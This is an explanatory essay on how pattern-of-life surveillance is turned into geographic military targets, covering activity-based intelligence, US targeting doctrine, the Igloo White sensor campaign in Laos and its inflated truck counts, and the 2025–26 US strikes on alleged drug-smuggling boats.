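# Pattern-of-life intelligence and the automated selection of places as military targets

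## How observed behaviour becomes a place to strike

Pattern-of-life intelligence is the study of how people, groups and vehicles behave over time, and of what happens at particular places. Analysts watch repeatedly to learn what is normal and look for departures from it. Armed forces use the results to guard bases, find hostages and choose targets, among other things. If the movement of people and vehicles around a road, river crossing, building or stretch of sea leads analysts to infer that an enemy is using it, a commander may order an attack on it. Such a place is a geographic target, unlike a named person, whom a force hunts wherever he goes.

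The practice goes back at least to the American bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply routes that North Vietnam ran through Laos in the 1960s, and computers were already involved then. Armed forces now use software much more, because sensors produce more data than people can look at. Programs label objects in video, link records from different sources, and rank or recommend targets. A person still formally decides, but how much that person can check depends on what went into the inference.

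### What a pattern can and cannot tell

In its simplest form, a pattern of life is a table of counts. *Integrating Activity Predictions in Knowledge Graphs* (Sculley, Stockton and Hare, 2025) builds one from invented data on a fishing vessel that spends each of a hundred days at one of three locations. The table shows how often the vessel made each possible move from one day to the next, including staying put. The estimated probability of going from one location to another is the number of moves from the first to the second divided by all moves that start from the first. Of the 32 recorded moves that start from location 1, 9 end at location 2, so if the vessel is at location 1 today, the estimated chance of finding it at location 2 tomorrow is 9/32, or about 28%. This model is called a Markov chain, which means that its forecast depends only on where the vessel is now.

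The model's makers gave it only three places, so its table has no row for a fourth harbour, and they acknowledge that this limits its use in the real world. A more serious limit is that the table contains nothing about why the vessel moves. A crew following fish, avoiding an inspector or carrying weapons could produce the same 9 in 32. Another hundred days of observation would make that figure more precise but would not reveal the crew's purpose.

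Military analysts are mostly interested in departures from routine. *Activity-Based Intelligence*, a 2015 article in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes patterns of life as a way to tell abnormal activity from normal and to notice when a "new normal" has set in. Activity-based intelligence starts from activity around a place rather than from a known target. Analysts tag every report with a place and a time, group reports that fall near the same point, and look for relations between the people and events there. But abnormal activity is not necessarily hostile. A wedding or a flood on the main road breaks the pattern, and a careful smuggler tries to keep to it, so a departure from routine is a reason to investigate further with other kinds of evidence.

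### Combining sources

Intelligence fusion means combining reports from different sources into one account of what is happening at a place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 2-0*, the American manual on intelligence in joint operations, lists "Exploit All Sources of Information and Intelligence" as a principle. Fusion is needed because every kind of source leaves something out.

Suppose about thirty vehicles drive a track across a mountain border each night without headlights. They could belong to arms smugglers, but they could equally belong to traders running cheap fuel past the customs post or to families fleeing a war in the valley below.

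Drone video shows the number of vehicles, their rough type, when they move, and whether men are loading them, but not the drivers' names or what lies under a tarpaulin. Radar that detects moving objects covers far more ground and works through cloud, but shows the objects only as dots. Intercepted signals can reveal which phones travel in the cabs, whom the users call and sometimes what the callers say. However, identifying a phone does not identify the person carrying it, and its position may be rough. An informant can know what is in the crates and who paid for them, but can also be mistaken, a week out of date, or trying to settle a feud. Public data, such as social media posts and market prices, may show that fuel costs twice as much across the border. Such data are sparse where few people post, and anyone can fake them.

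Activity-based analysts try not to favour any of these. *Activity-Based Intelligence* says that an intercept whose margin of error covers a whole city should get the same initial consideration as a report with exact coordinates, because it may help another analyst work out where to look. The article adds that analysts must still allow for each source's reliability, but there is no formula for doing so. Pangea Research's *What is All-Source Intelligence?*, a newsletter summary of American doctrine, leaves analysts to decide which information carries weight and how to resolve conflicts between sources.

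Activity-based intelligence also changes the order of work. Traditionally, each specialist examines his own material first, and somebody else combines the finished reports. In activity-based intelligence, the raw data is combined before anyone has studied it closely. The *Joint Force Quarterly* article illustrates the benefit with the chemical attack in Syria of 21 August 2013. The White House later disclosed that American agencies had collected human, signals and imagery intelligence on the preparations in the three days before the attack. The article describes a hypothetical imagery analyst who looks at the site and notices nothing unusual. If the analyst had known of an intercepted order to use the weapons, the ordinary-looking activity might have stood out.

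A false tip can spread when an analyst reads a picture with the tip already in mind, because the reading is then no longer independent evidence. If an informant has reported rockets on the mountain track, a long shape under a tarpaulin starts to look like a rocket. The file will then seem to contain two independent sources, even though the analyst's reading was shaped by the informant's report.

### Iraq, Afghanistan and the growth of the method

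The Pentagon introduced the concept of "persistent surveillance" in its 2001 defence review, and around the 2006 review declared it a capability vital to the war in Iraq. Analysts who had tracked Soviet divisions knew what equipment and formations to look for. Insurgents in Iraq lived among civilians and owned little that looked different on camera from civilian property, so persistent surveillance was appealing as a way to watch their behaviour instead.

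American and allied forces organised the hunt for high-value targets as a loop: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location* (Al Nahyan, 2019), written by an officer studying at the US Marine Corps University, describes the stages. "Find" produces a starting point, usually a wanted individual. During "fix", surveillance continues until analysts have his pattern of life. "Finish" is the raid or strike, and the remaining stages turn what it yields into new leads. The loop is built around people, but the paper also mentions prospective tools that would classify places, by inferring a building's purpose from the pattern of life around it.

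He expects artificial intelligence to reduce civilian casualties, mainly because tired analysts fall back on quick guesses and machines do not tire. This is a prediction, not a measured result, and it covers only mistakes caused by fatigue. A program that mistakes fuel tankers for missile carriers is as likely to do so at any time of day.

The pressure to automate came from the growth in surveillance data. According to *Activity-Based Intelligence*, the Predator drone's video at the start of the period covered an area of 0.1 by 0.1 kilometres, which operators likened to looking through a soda straw. The wide-area sensors then on order would cover 30 by 30 kilometres, or 90,000 times the area. The number of analysts did not grow to match, and many complained that they had too much data to handle. Even in Afghanistan, where surveillance aircraft flew in layers and nobody contested the airspace,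 a timely and coherent picture was rare, and larger than expected insurgent forces still surprised coalition troops. After the war there ended, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/23*, a doctrine note on surveillance and reconnaissance, identified activity-based intelligence as the preferred way of working in future.

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, presents a 2003 operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan as a model. A task force used intercepts, informants and imagery to follow a target until analysts had established "an exploitable pattern". Teams then broadcast radio warnings and put up posters telling civilians to avoid the area. On the night of 16 September an AC-130 gunship attacked, and the task force counted eight enemy dead. That count is the task force's own, taken from an article by officers in an army journal, so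 the case is better evidence of the intended method than of its results.

The warnings protected civilians and also changed what could be inferred from movement. Once most villagers have left, anyone still walking in the hills is more likely to be a fighter, though a shepherd who never heard the broadcast would look the same from the air. Intelligence indicated that fighters in the area were later ordered to split into groups of two to five to avoid presenting a large target. The old pattern disappeared, and the new one, a few people walking together, is one that civilians share.

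### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on people whom the attacker selects by their behaviour rather than their identity. The blog emptywheel, in *"Pattern of Life" Drone Strikes* (2010), quoted a *Los Angeles Times* report, based on accounts from current and former counter-terrorism officials, that the CIA had secret permission to attack suspected militants in Pakistan's border region without knowing their names. The Bush administration had approved this two years earlier and President Obama had continued it. Officials called the analysis used to choose targets "pattern of life". According to the blog, this analysis was the basis for most of the drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which had by then killed more than 500 people.

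An attacker who targets a named man can be wrong about his identity or location, but can often discover the mistake later. In a signature strike, the target is chosen for his behaviour, so there is no name to check. Proving the strike was a mistake requires showing that the analysts misread that behaviour, which is much harder. A strike on a place because of the traffic around it has the same weakness.

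### Targets, lists and checks

Official definitions differ on whether an area can be a target. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes "any area, structure, object, person, or group of people" against which a force can act. The United States entered a reservation because its definition is narrower. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary, and they sort targets into five types: facility, individual, virtual, equipment and organisation. A mountainside fits none of these well, but a crossing can count as a facility once somebody has established what it does for the enemy.

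So the argument depends on function, and according to the manual, functional characteristics are "often difficult to discern". People or sensors can generally detect physical characteristics, such as size, shape and heat, but function has to be inferred from known facts. A named man remains the same person when he moves, but a place can lose its function with no visible change. A crossing, for example, is easy to hit because it never moves, but its function depends on who is using it and can end overnight.

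American doctrine also separates targets by timing. Deliberate targeting produces planned targets, which staff have studied and listed in advance, such as a bridge that has been on a list for months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which appear or become reachable during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, such as a riverbank where lorries began unloading an hour ago. The same general standards apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. The typical danger with a planned target like the bridge is that the information is old, while at the riverbank staff have fresh information but little time to understand it.

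Both kinds pass through the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases. The commander sets objectives. Staff develop and rank targets, then match weapons to them and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. The commander approves a list and assigns forces. Units plan and carry out the attack, checking that the target is still valid, and staff assess the result. The cycle draws on a targeting database, in which each regional command keeps records of sites and their military function, with an electronic folder for each target.

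Target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, takes place in the second phase. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* added it to target development, and the 2018 edition makes it optional. The commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet a target when he thinks it has a high risk of being mischaracterised or may have both civilian and military uses, but their answers do not bind him. The manual advises against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases.

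Vetting targets only when the commander suspects an error makes sense when analysts are scarce, but it means that a target everyone is confidently wrong about is the least likely to be vetted. Validation, the next check, does not solve this problem. A board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law. If the folder describes a school as a barracks, the board can apply the law correctly to a barracks and still approve a strike on the school.

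An attacker may legally strike a place only if it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Those who plan the attack must do everything feasible to verify this. Even if the place qualifies, the proportionality rule forbids the attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. These rules are hardest to apply to roads and crossings that fighters share with civilians.

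### Six steps, and one mountain track

The official phases follow the flow of orders and paperwork. Dividing the work by the kind of judgement involved makes it easier to find where a mistake entered. The steps are then observing, linking observations, interpreting them, verifying that the interpretation is true now, weighing the harm to civilians, and authorising the strike.

Surveillance of the mountain track shows about thirty pickups and small lorries a night, driving without lights between eleven and three. This pattern does not rule out any of the explanations for the traffic, because smugglers, fuel traders and frightened families all have good reason to drive in the dark.

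Linking combines separate sightings of the same vehicle or phone into a journey. If the same lorries go out full and come back empty night after night, they are probably not carrying fleeing families, who mostly leave once and in one direction. However, a driver whom families pay for the trip would also go back and forth. If a phone in one of the cabs also spent last Thursday at a militia's depot, that would be some evidence that the lorries carry arms. Ordinary events can cause false links, as when one lorry goes under trees and a similar one comes out, or when a phone changes hands.

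Sensor data alone cannot show whether the cargo is arms or fuel. Jerrycans and ammunition boxes look much alike under a cover. The phone at the depot does not settle the question either, because the militia taxes everybody who uses the road, so every honest fuel trader will have been in touch with it. Even if the cargo is fuel, the buyer may be the militia's own motor pool. Settling the matter requires local knowledge: the price of fuel on each side, who has run this trade and for how long, who collects the toll, and whether a village down the valley emptied last week. None of that is in the video or the radar tracks, so a program that has learned only from sensor data cannot supply it, and somebody has to know it already or know whom to ask.

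Suppose the analysts are right that the track carries arms in March. In April the shelling reaches the valley, the smugglers move to another route, and families start to leave by this one. The nightly count of vehicles stays near thirty. Linking ruled out families for March, but ruling them out again requires verification, a fresh look at the vehicles on the night in question.

In weighing a strike, planners consider who else would suffer. The track may be the village's only way to a clinic, or a few traders may drive among the smugglers. A commander might therefore choose to crater an empty stretch at midday. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no numerical process alone may decide a strike that could kill civilians. Any estimate of civilian harm still depends on the earlier interpretation of who uses the road. If analysts have already classed every driver as a smuggler, they will count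 no civilians on the road.

The officer who authorises a strike works from the file and adds no new facts to it. People tend to drop the analysts' doubts as they pass the file up the chain of command. "Probably arms, possibly fuel" becomes "arms route" on a briefing slide, and the officer approves the strike based on a claim that none of the analysts were certain of.

### Names for the errors

In statistics, the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a method flags, and the base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. If arms convoys are rare in a region's night traffic, even a method with a low false alarm rate can flag more innocent vehicles than guilty ones.

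The other two come from psychology. Confirmation bias is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, as with the shape under the tarpaulin after the informant's tip. Automation bias is accepting an output without enough checking because it came from a machine.

Automation bias matters most with decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend options for a person who formally decides. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of published reports and debates, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn that in some situations people may not be involved enough or think critically enough about what such systems produce. They are wary even of the word "support", because a system can also diminish people's role. Older systems followed fixed rules and gave the same answer to the same input. The review's example is calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel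 and speed, which an officer can check on paper. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large datasets, and even specialists often struggle to trace how input became output. To check a score from one of these systems, an officer has to go back to the video and intercepts himself, if he has access to them and enough time.

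## Igloo White: sensors and computers on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had lost confidence in the bombing of North Vietnam, which was not stopping the North from supplying its war in the South. That summer a group of scientists known as the Jason Summer Study recommended using electronics to help attack the supply routes outside North Vietnam. According to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2005), they wanted aircraft to scatter microphones adapted from submarine hunting, along with thousands of tiny mines that would only make a noise when someone stepped or drove on them. The microphones would pick up the noise, an aircraft overhead would relay it to a control centre, and analysts who knew where each microphone lay would send bombers to the spot. The scientists estimated the cost at about $800 million, excluding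 the aircraft. They also warned that the North Vietnamese might trick the sensors, sweep up the mines or find routes without sensors.

From late 1967 until early 1973, the Air Force used a system of sensors and computers, code-named Igloo White, to find targets on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. It was the first large attempt to choose targets on a supply route by machine. From November 1968 to the spring of 1972, it guided a series of bombing campaigns called Commando Hunt. The odd-numbered campaigns took place in the dry season, when most of the trucks moved.

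### From the roadside to the aircraft

The two main kinds of early sensor were acoustic and seismic. An acoustic sensor hung from the trees by its parachute and transmitted sound, while a seismic sensor stuck nose-first in the soil and detected vibrations from passing vehicles. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the trail, according to Correll's *Air Force Magazine* article *Igloo White*. The sensors were cheap by military standards. In 1972 the basic seismic model cost $619, and a combined acoustic and seismic model cost $1,452.

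A patrolling EC-121 aircraft received the signals and relayed them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, run by a unit called Task Force Alpha. An IBM computer there stored the data. Target analysts called it up and, if they decided it showed something worth attacking, alerted a flying command post in a converted C-130 transport, where a controller called in the strike.

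The first sensors broadcast continuously until their batteries died. From October 1968 the Air Force had models that operators at Nakhon Phanom could switch on and off remotely, or leave silent to count vibrations and send the total on command. This saved the batteries, but operators already had to know roughly when the trucks usually ran.

The basic calculation is simple. Take an invented example, with sensors A, B and C a kilometre apart along a road that runs south. A fires at 21:00, B at 21:04 and C at 21:08. The order shows that the convoy is heading south. It covers a kilometre in four minutes, which is 15 kilometres an hour. If there is a ford 5 kilometres beyond C, the first truck should reach it 20 minutes after passing C, at 21:28, and an aircraft can time its bombs for that minute. If B goes on firing for two minutes, the column is about 500 metres long, or roughly ten trucks at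 50-metre intervals. (This is a slight overestimate, because a seismic sensor also reacts to a truck shortly before and after it passes.)

The forecast can easily be wrong. If mud slows the trucks to 12 kilometres an hour after C, they will still be a kilometre short of the ford at 21:28. The calculation also assumes that the same convoy set off all three sensors. If one truck turned off the road after A and another pulled out of a hidden truck park just before B, the sensors could record the same three times even though no truck had driven the whole way from A to C.

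In early 1969 Task Force Alpha laid out zones along known truck routes, each with three strings of sensors that measured a convoy's size, direction and speed. Later that season it began sending convoys' predicted positions to F-4 fighter-bombers with radio navigation, which arrived at the predicted time and covered the area with small bombs. A technique called Commando Bolt developed this further. CHECO (2020), a once-secret report by the Air Force's wartime history programme on operations in Laos in 1970 and 1971, describes aircraft circling near long strings of sensors in bad weather until the computer estimated when trucks would pass a chosen point. If no trucks came while an aircraft was there, the crew bombed one of several fixed points that Task Force Alpha had picked for the day.

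Crews flew 2,586 Commando Bolt strikes against moving trucks between October 1970 and April 1971 and reported 338 trucks destroyed, about one for every eight strikes. Air Force analysts thought this count was too low but had no other evidence to use. Over a slightly different period, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of such strikes.

### What the computers did and what people added

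Machines did nearly all the observing on the monitored roads and much of the linking, two of the six steps. The computers stored the sensor signals and estimated when trucks would arrive. In 1969 Task Force Alpha set up a program that divided the area into sectors and compared the traffic in neighbouring ones. If a convoy entered one sector and never appeared in the next, analysts had reason to look for a depot or a truck park in between.

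Traffic on the trail was much easier to interpret than traffic on the mountain track in the previous section. The North Vietnamese army had built most of this road network through thinly populated jungle, where the local people were subsistence farmers. A truck there at night was very probably military (a high base rate), so the analysts did not have to work out each driver's purpose. They mostly had to decide whether a signal came from a truck, and where the truck was.

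Interpreting the sensor data still took skill. An acoustic sensor could pick up sounds from any direction up to a kilometre away, so the analyst had to know the terrain and roads. Colonel Lee Burcham, who headed targeting at Task Force Alpha during the first campaign, recalled recordings of voices that might have been the enemy but might equally have been radio interference from an American airfield or the Saigon police. Somebody had to recognise the language before anyone attacked. A later sensor that detected the ignition systems of petrol engines also responded to lightning. When the Air Force tested 44 of these sensors in 1971, they agreed with the other sensors about 80 percent of the time, and they could not detect diesel engines.

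Parked trucks make no noise for sensors to pick up, but people on the ground sometimes found them. In August 1969 one of the CIA's roadwatch teams, small patrols that spied on the trail, came across 52 camouflaged trucks in storage for the dry season. The team could not find the place on the standard maps, so the CIA sent the team back with explosives, and aircraft used the burning trucks as a marker.

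Verification depended on the weather and the type of strike. On a clear night, a gunship crew could look for the trucks with its own sensors before firing, but in a Commando Bolt attack through cloud, the crew relied on the computer's estimate instead.

Officials mostly considered the danger to civilians in advance and area by area. The American embassy in Vientiane, which had records of friendly villages and prisoner-of-war camps, had to approve the areas where B-52s could bomb. During the first campaign, it also declared certain stretches of road free-fire zones, where fighter-bomber crews could attack without a separate decision about who might be using the road that night.

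Officers still authorised the strikes, though they disagreed about which officers should do so. For most of the first campaign, controllers sitting near the analysts at Nakhon Phanom could direct aircraft themselves. Before it ended, the Seventh Air Force, the command in Saigon that ran the air war, made them work through the flying command post. One reason was that radio signals from Nakhon Phanom faded over the southern part of the trail. Nalty thinks a more likely reason was the feeling, which General David Jones of the Seventh Air Force later expressed, that the "sensor business" was trying to run the whole operation.

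The machines also detected far more truck movements than people could use. In the 1969–70 dry season Task Force Alpha passed about 4 percent of its detections to the flying command post, which passed about an eighth of those to aircrews. About one detection in 200 therefore reached a crew by that route, and these detections led to less than 1 percent of the trucks claimed. From October 1970 Task Force Alpha could radio crews directly all along the trail, and by March and April 1971 it was passing on about 30 percent of its detections. Crews credited these reports with 1,885 trucks destroyed in those two months. But CHECO points out that nobody could know how many trucks the same crews would have found on their own.

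### Counting trucks

The Air Force judged the campaigns largely by its own counts. It counted the trucks that crews said they had hit, and compared the supplies that entered Laos from North Vietnam ("input") with those that left it for South Vietnam and Cambodia ("throughput"). The table's figures for the first dry season come from Nalty, and those for the other two come from CHECO.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed | Trucks claimed damaged | Air Force estimate of supplies getting through |
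|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 (Commando Hunt I) | 4,356 | 1,653 | 18% |
| 1969–70 (Commando Hunt III) | 6,428 | 3,604 | about 33% |
| 1970–71 (Commando Hunt V) | 16,226 | 4,700 | about 14% |

The total for 1970–71 was not credible even within the Air Force. Crews claimed to have hit more trucks than American intelligence thought North Vietnam owned, yet reconnaissance aircraft still photographed thousands there, and others were still driving through Laos. Sensors had detected about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos than going back. Adding 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that were already in Laos brought the figure to 6,000, less than a third of the number claimed. North Vietnam's orders suggested a similar figure. It asked its allies for a record 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the following year, and not all of them were for Laos.

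Much of the inflation came from one counting rule. AC-130 gunships flew about 9 percent of the attacks on trucks that season and made about 61 percent of the claims. Their crews reported a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre shell hit it, even if the truck did not burn or explode, and as damaged if the shell landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered this rule, and the CHECO report could not explain how it began. Near the end of the season, the Air Force tested the rule by firing at ordinary American trucks at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. Near misses did little more than flatten tyres, and some direct hits caused only damage that a mechanic could easily repair.

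The Seventh Air Force then ruled that a truck had to burn or explode to count as destroyed. It did not change the season's official total, but it estimated that under the new rule the gunships' count would have fallen from 10,112 destroyed trucks to 4,595, and the total for all aircraft to about 11,000 destroyed and 8,000 damaged. In the same data, claims of trucks destroyed or damaged had already doubled from one year to the next, while the fires and explosions reported with them fell from about 22,000 to 16,000, as one would expect if crews had begun counting hits that caused no fire or explosion.

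In November 1967, the share of attacked trucks that pilots in Laos reported as destroyed, rather than damaged, suddenly rose from about half to nearly three quarters. The CIA suggested that the pilots might simply have changed their criterion for calling a truck destroyed, and it was already warning that their claims did not accurately measure destruction.

Even 11,000 was well above the 6,000 that were possible given the traffic figures. Part of the remaining gap may come from trucks that crews honestly counted as destroyed, using the correct rule, but that were back on the road a month later. The Bien Hoa test showed that a truck could burn for some time without being a total loss, and North Vietnamese mechanics could salvage parts from one wreck to repair another.

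Photographs mostly failed to show wrecks where kills had been claimed. In the 1969–70 season a reconnaissance wing was asked to check 4,747 claimed kills. It took good pictures of most of the places but confirmed only 171 kills. The wing's commander accepted that some coordinates were wrong and that the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks under the trees, but he still thought the number confirmed should have been much higher.

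The map coordinates were inaccurate. Photo interpreters found errors of several thousand metres on the standard maps of southern Laos. In October 1970, B-52 bombs were landing an average of 1,600 feet from the intended point on one stretch of road because of an error in the charts, even though the bombing equipment was working properly. Failing to find a wreck therefore did not show that a claim was false, and the Air Force did not reduce its totals when photographs were lacking.

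Analysts used these same reports to estimate the supplies destroyed. In the first campaign they counted 2.09 tons of cargo as destroyed for each truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for each truck damaged, and added more for fires and explosions at depots. They also estimated that air attacks had killed 20,723 people, partly by assuming that 5 percent of the troops coming down the trail had died. Nalty, writing for the Air Force's own history office, calls this method "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics". The decimal places in the cargo figures also suggest more precision than the estimates had.

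### Decoys, bypasses and boats

The North Vietnamese deliberately added to the confusion. They hung vines and cut branches on trellises over the roads, and built dummy truck parks with vehicles of wood or canvas. They made the dummies visible from the air but not so obvious that an observer would suspect them. Sometimes they left cans of fuel inside wrecked trucks. When gunfire set the fuel alight, the glare blinded the aircraft's infrared sensors and the crew thought they had destroyed a working truck. The stricter counting rule of 1971 did not solve this problem, because a decoy full of fuel looked like a working truck when it burned.

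A simpler way to evade the roadside sensors was to drive where there were none. The trail grew to about 4,000 miles of roads, tracks and rivers, with parallel routes that let traffic go round a blocked stretch. The North Vietnamese had thousands of engineers and labourers to build new routes. In the 1970–71 season the Americans bombed four areas near the border so heavily that the ground turned to powder, which made it easier for the road crews to clear a new path after each raid. When one strike buried a road under a landslide 200 yards long and 20 to 30 feet high, the crews cleared it in a day under continuous air attack.

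Sensors helped reveal some of these bypasses. If bombers had cut a road but sensors further along still detected trucks, analysts knew there must be another way round and could send aircraft to photograph the area. But this worked only where the bypass rejoined a monitored road. In early 1971, South Vietnamese troops who entered Laos in Operation Lam Son 719 found many more usable roads than the Americans had expected, including routes that observers flying above 1,500 feet could not see.

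By February 1971, sensors had detected only 11 vehicles using the road that the Americans treated as the main gateway for trucks into Cambodia. The American command in South Vietnam thought the supplies were probably travelling down a nearby river and then crossing the border by oxcart and bicycle. Official estimates put river traffic at less than 1 percent of all throughput, although the North Vietnamese had hundreds of boats.

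### What still got through

Because of these gaps, the sensors could not serve as a neutral check on the crews. In May 1970 the Air Force's Pacific headquarters asked the Seventh Air Force how crews could have hit nearly 10,000 trucks during the season when sensors had shown at most 2,100 entering Laos and not returning. The Seventh Air Force replied that the sensors missed a large share of the traffic. This may well have been true, but it undermined the command's other claim to success, its low estimate of how much got through. That estimate came almost entirely from sensors on the roads out of Laos, and if the sensors were missing many of the trucks coming in, they were probably missing many going out too.

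The Air Force estimated throughput at about 7,000 tons for the main part of the 1970–71 season, but there were signs that this was too low. Its Pacific headquarters found that about 5,000 more tons had gone into a single area, Chavane, 25 miles from South Vietnam, than had been seen coming out. Some of that may have been used up or destroyed, but the rest could have been stored for the next dry season. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later estimated that throughput and stockpiles together came to about a quarter of input for the year to October 1971. They concluded that North Vietnam could keep up the war at the existing level almost indefinitely, with some capacity for limited offensives.

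Civilian officials had been more sceptical for years. A study sponsored by the Defense Secretary's office after the 1969–70 season found that enough supplies had reached South Vietnam to support more fighting than the North had chosen to do. It also concluded that 85 percent of the enemy's supplies had come from sources the bombing did not affect, at least before American and South Vietnamese troops entered Cambodia in 1970. The CIA dismissed the Air Force's statistics as a "numbers game" and argued that the bombing should be judged only by what the enemy could do in South Vietnam. It thought the bombing was at most an inconvenience by that standard.

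The Joint Chiefs reasonably asked why, if the North had so much spare capacity, it kept enlarging the trail and left its troops short of food, medicine and equipment. Communist troops in parts of South Vietnam did go hungry in 1969, and General Jones credited the bombing with helping to prevent another large offensive that year. But the offensive of early 1968 had also used up men and supplies, and ground troops had captured stores, so the shortages do not show how much the bombing contributed.

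Igloo White's defenders had a stronger case when they argued that it was good at detection. Roadwatch teams reported slowly and often didn't say which way the trucks were going, and aircraft could not bomb near the teams. Pilots and cameras were of little use in cloud. Sensors worked day and night in all weather, and below the bombed areas at the border they were often the only way to tell whether traffic was moving. After the first campaign, the Seventh Air Force surveyed aircrews and staff officers and received 159 replies. Of these, 73 percent called Task Force Alpha's contribution valuable or highly valuable, but 56 percent named visual reconnaissance as the main influence on their own planning, and only 27 percent the sensors.

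The last Commando Hunt campaign ended in March 1972, when North Vietnam invaded the South in strength. The bombing had arguably held off a major offensive while most American ground troops went home, but enough supplies for one had evidently got through. Nalty concludes that the campaigns only inconvenienced the North Vietnamese, and blames the jungle, their resilience, the limits of the technology and the Americans' poor knowledge of the trail.

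## United States strikes on boats along drug routes

On 2 September 2025, American special operations forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people aboard. The Trump administration said the boat was carrying drugs. It has since attacked dozens more boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Southern Spear. The 73rd attack disclosed by the military killed six people on 30 November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). That attack raised the death toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*, or at least 249, according to the news agency UPI. A month earlier, the toll was at least 240 in over 70 strikes, according to *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat*, an Associated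 Press report in The Korea Times.

These totals come from adding up the military's announcements. Southern Command, the headquarters for American operations in most of Latin America, told the Pentagon's inspector general in April 2026 that it could not release a full account of its strikes. The most detailed public tally is in *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh 2026), a report for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group that wants the strikes to stop. Isacson and Walsh counted 63 attacks on 67 boats by 14 July 2026. Of those attacks, 44 were in the eastern Pacific and 17 in the Caribbean, and the military gave no location for the other two. Their figure of 221 dead includes 23 people who survived the explosions but were not recovered from the sea.

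Fishermen, passengers and smugglers all use the waters off Venezuela, Colombia and Ecuador, often in the same kind of boat. This makes the waters more like the mountain track than the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where a truck driving at night was very probably military.

### What officials have said about the boats

Southern Command usually posts a short video of each strike with a few lines of text. On 30 November it said that it had hit a "go-fast vessel" on "established narco-trafficking routes", and that "confirmed intelligence" had shown the boat was involved in trafficking. The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) describes a go-fast vessel as a narrow, high-powered boat of the kind smugglers favour. The command did not say where the boat was, what it carried, who was on board or which group they worked for. Many boats that are not involved in trafficking are also fast and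 use the same waters, so the case for each strike depends on the intelligence, which the military has not disclosed.

President Trump said that a strike on 15 September 2025 had left bags of cocaine and fentanyl scattered over the ocean, and that there was recorded evidence of the crew setting out. The video released at the time shows a small boat exploding in flames, according to Democracy Now!'s *Alejandro Was Murdered* (2025). The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, says he died in this strike while fishing for tuna and marlin. The *New York Times* found that he sometimes piloted boats for other people, so he could have been carrying something illegal, knowingly or not. Any bags seen in the water afterwards would be good evidence about the cargo, but they wouldn't show what the officers knew when they fired.

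In November 2025, a burned boat and two bodies washed ashore in La Guajira, in northern Colombia, two days after a witness there filmed smoke rising from a vessel at sea. Packets also washed up, some of which reportedly held traces of what looked and smelled like marijuana. It is quite possible that many of the boats carried drugs, but an explosion usually destroys the evidence that would show whether they did.

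After a closed briefing in autumn 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said officials had told members of Congress that they did not need to identify the people on a boat. The officials only had to "prove a connection" to one of the listed drug gangs, even one "as much as three hops away", according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. A hop is one link in a chain of contacts. If a gang pays a smuggler, who rents a boat from an owner, who hires a deckhand, the deckhand is three hops from the gang. If each person in a coastal district had 20 contacts, three hops from one gang member could reach up to 8,000 people (20 × 20 × 20). Many of those contacts would overlap, but in a small fishing town that could still be nearly everyone.

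Responsible Statecraft, citing The Intercept, reports that military briefers also admitted to Congress that they could not meet the standard of evidence needed to hold or prosecute survivors. The intelligence may still have been good, since the government might refuse to reveal even a convincing intercepted call in court. But Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said in April 2026 that he had read the files on roughly the first 46 strikes. He saw a "profound mismatch" between the strikes and the assumptions in the administration's legal opinion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon's internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*.

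The announcements and the press accounts of how commanders ordered the strikes do not show that artificial intelligence selected any of the boats. Software may have helped to track vessels or link phones, but the secrecy around the intelligence makes it impossible to tell. According to announcements made by mid-July 2026, General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, authorised 30 strikes, Trump 19 and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, 14.

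### One boat, several trades

A boat's route can be evidence that it is smuggling, but does not show what it is carrying on a given day. If the Coast Guard has often found cocaine on boats taking a certain route from a port, the next fast boat on that route deserves a closer look. People familiar with boat traffic along the Colombian and Venezuelan coast told El CLIP, a Latin American investigative outlet, that boats often carry drugs on the way out and passengers on the way back. Estefanía Ciro, a Colombian drug policy researcher, said that in many places in La Guajira people carry marijuana one day, cocaine another and fish another. Analysts could follow such a boat for months, correctly conclude that it smuggles cocaine, and still attack it on a day when it has none.

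The route is also weak evidence of where the drugs are going. A *Washington Post* analysis found that traffickers use Trinidad and Tobago far more often as a gateway to Europe than to the United States. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the first boat was probably heading for Trinidad or another Caribbean country.

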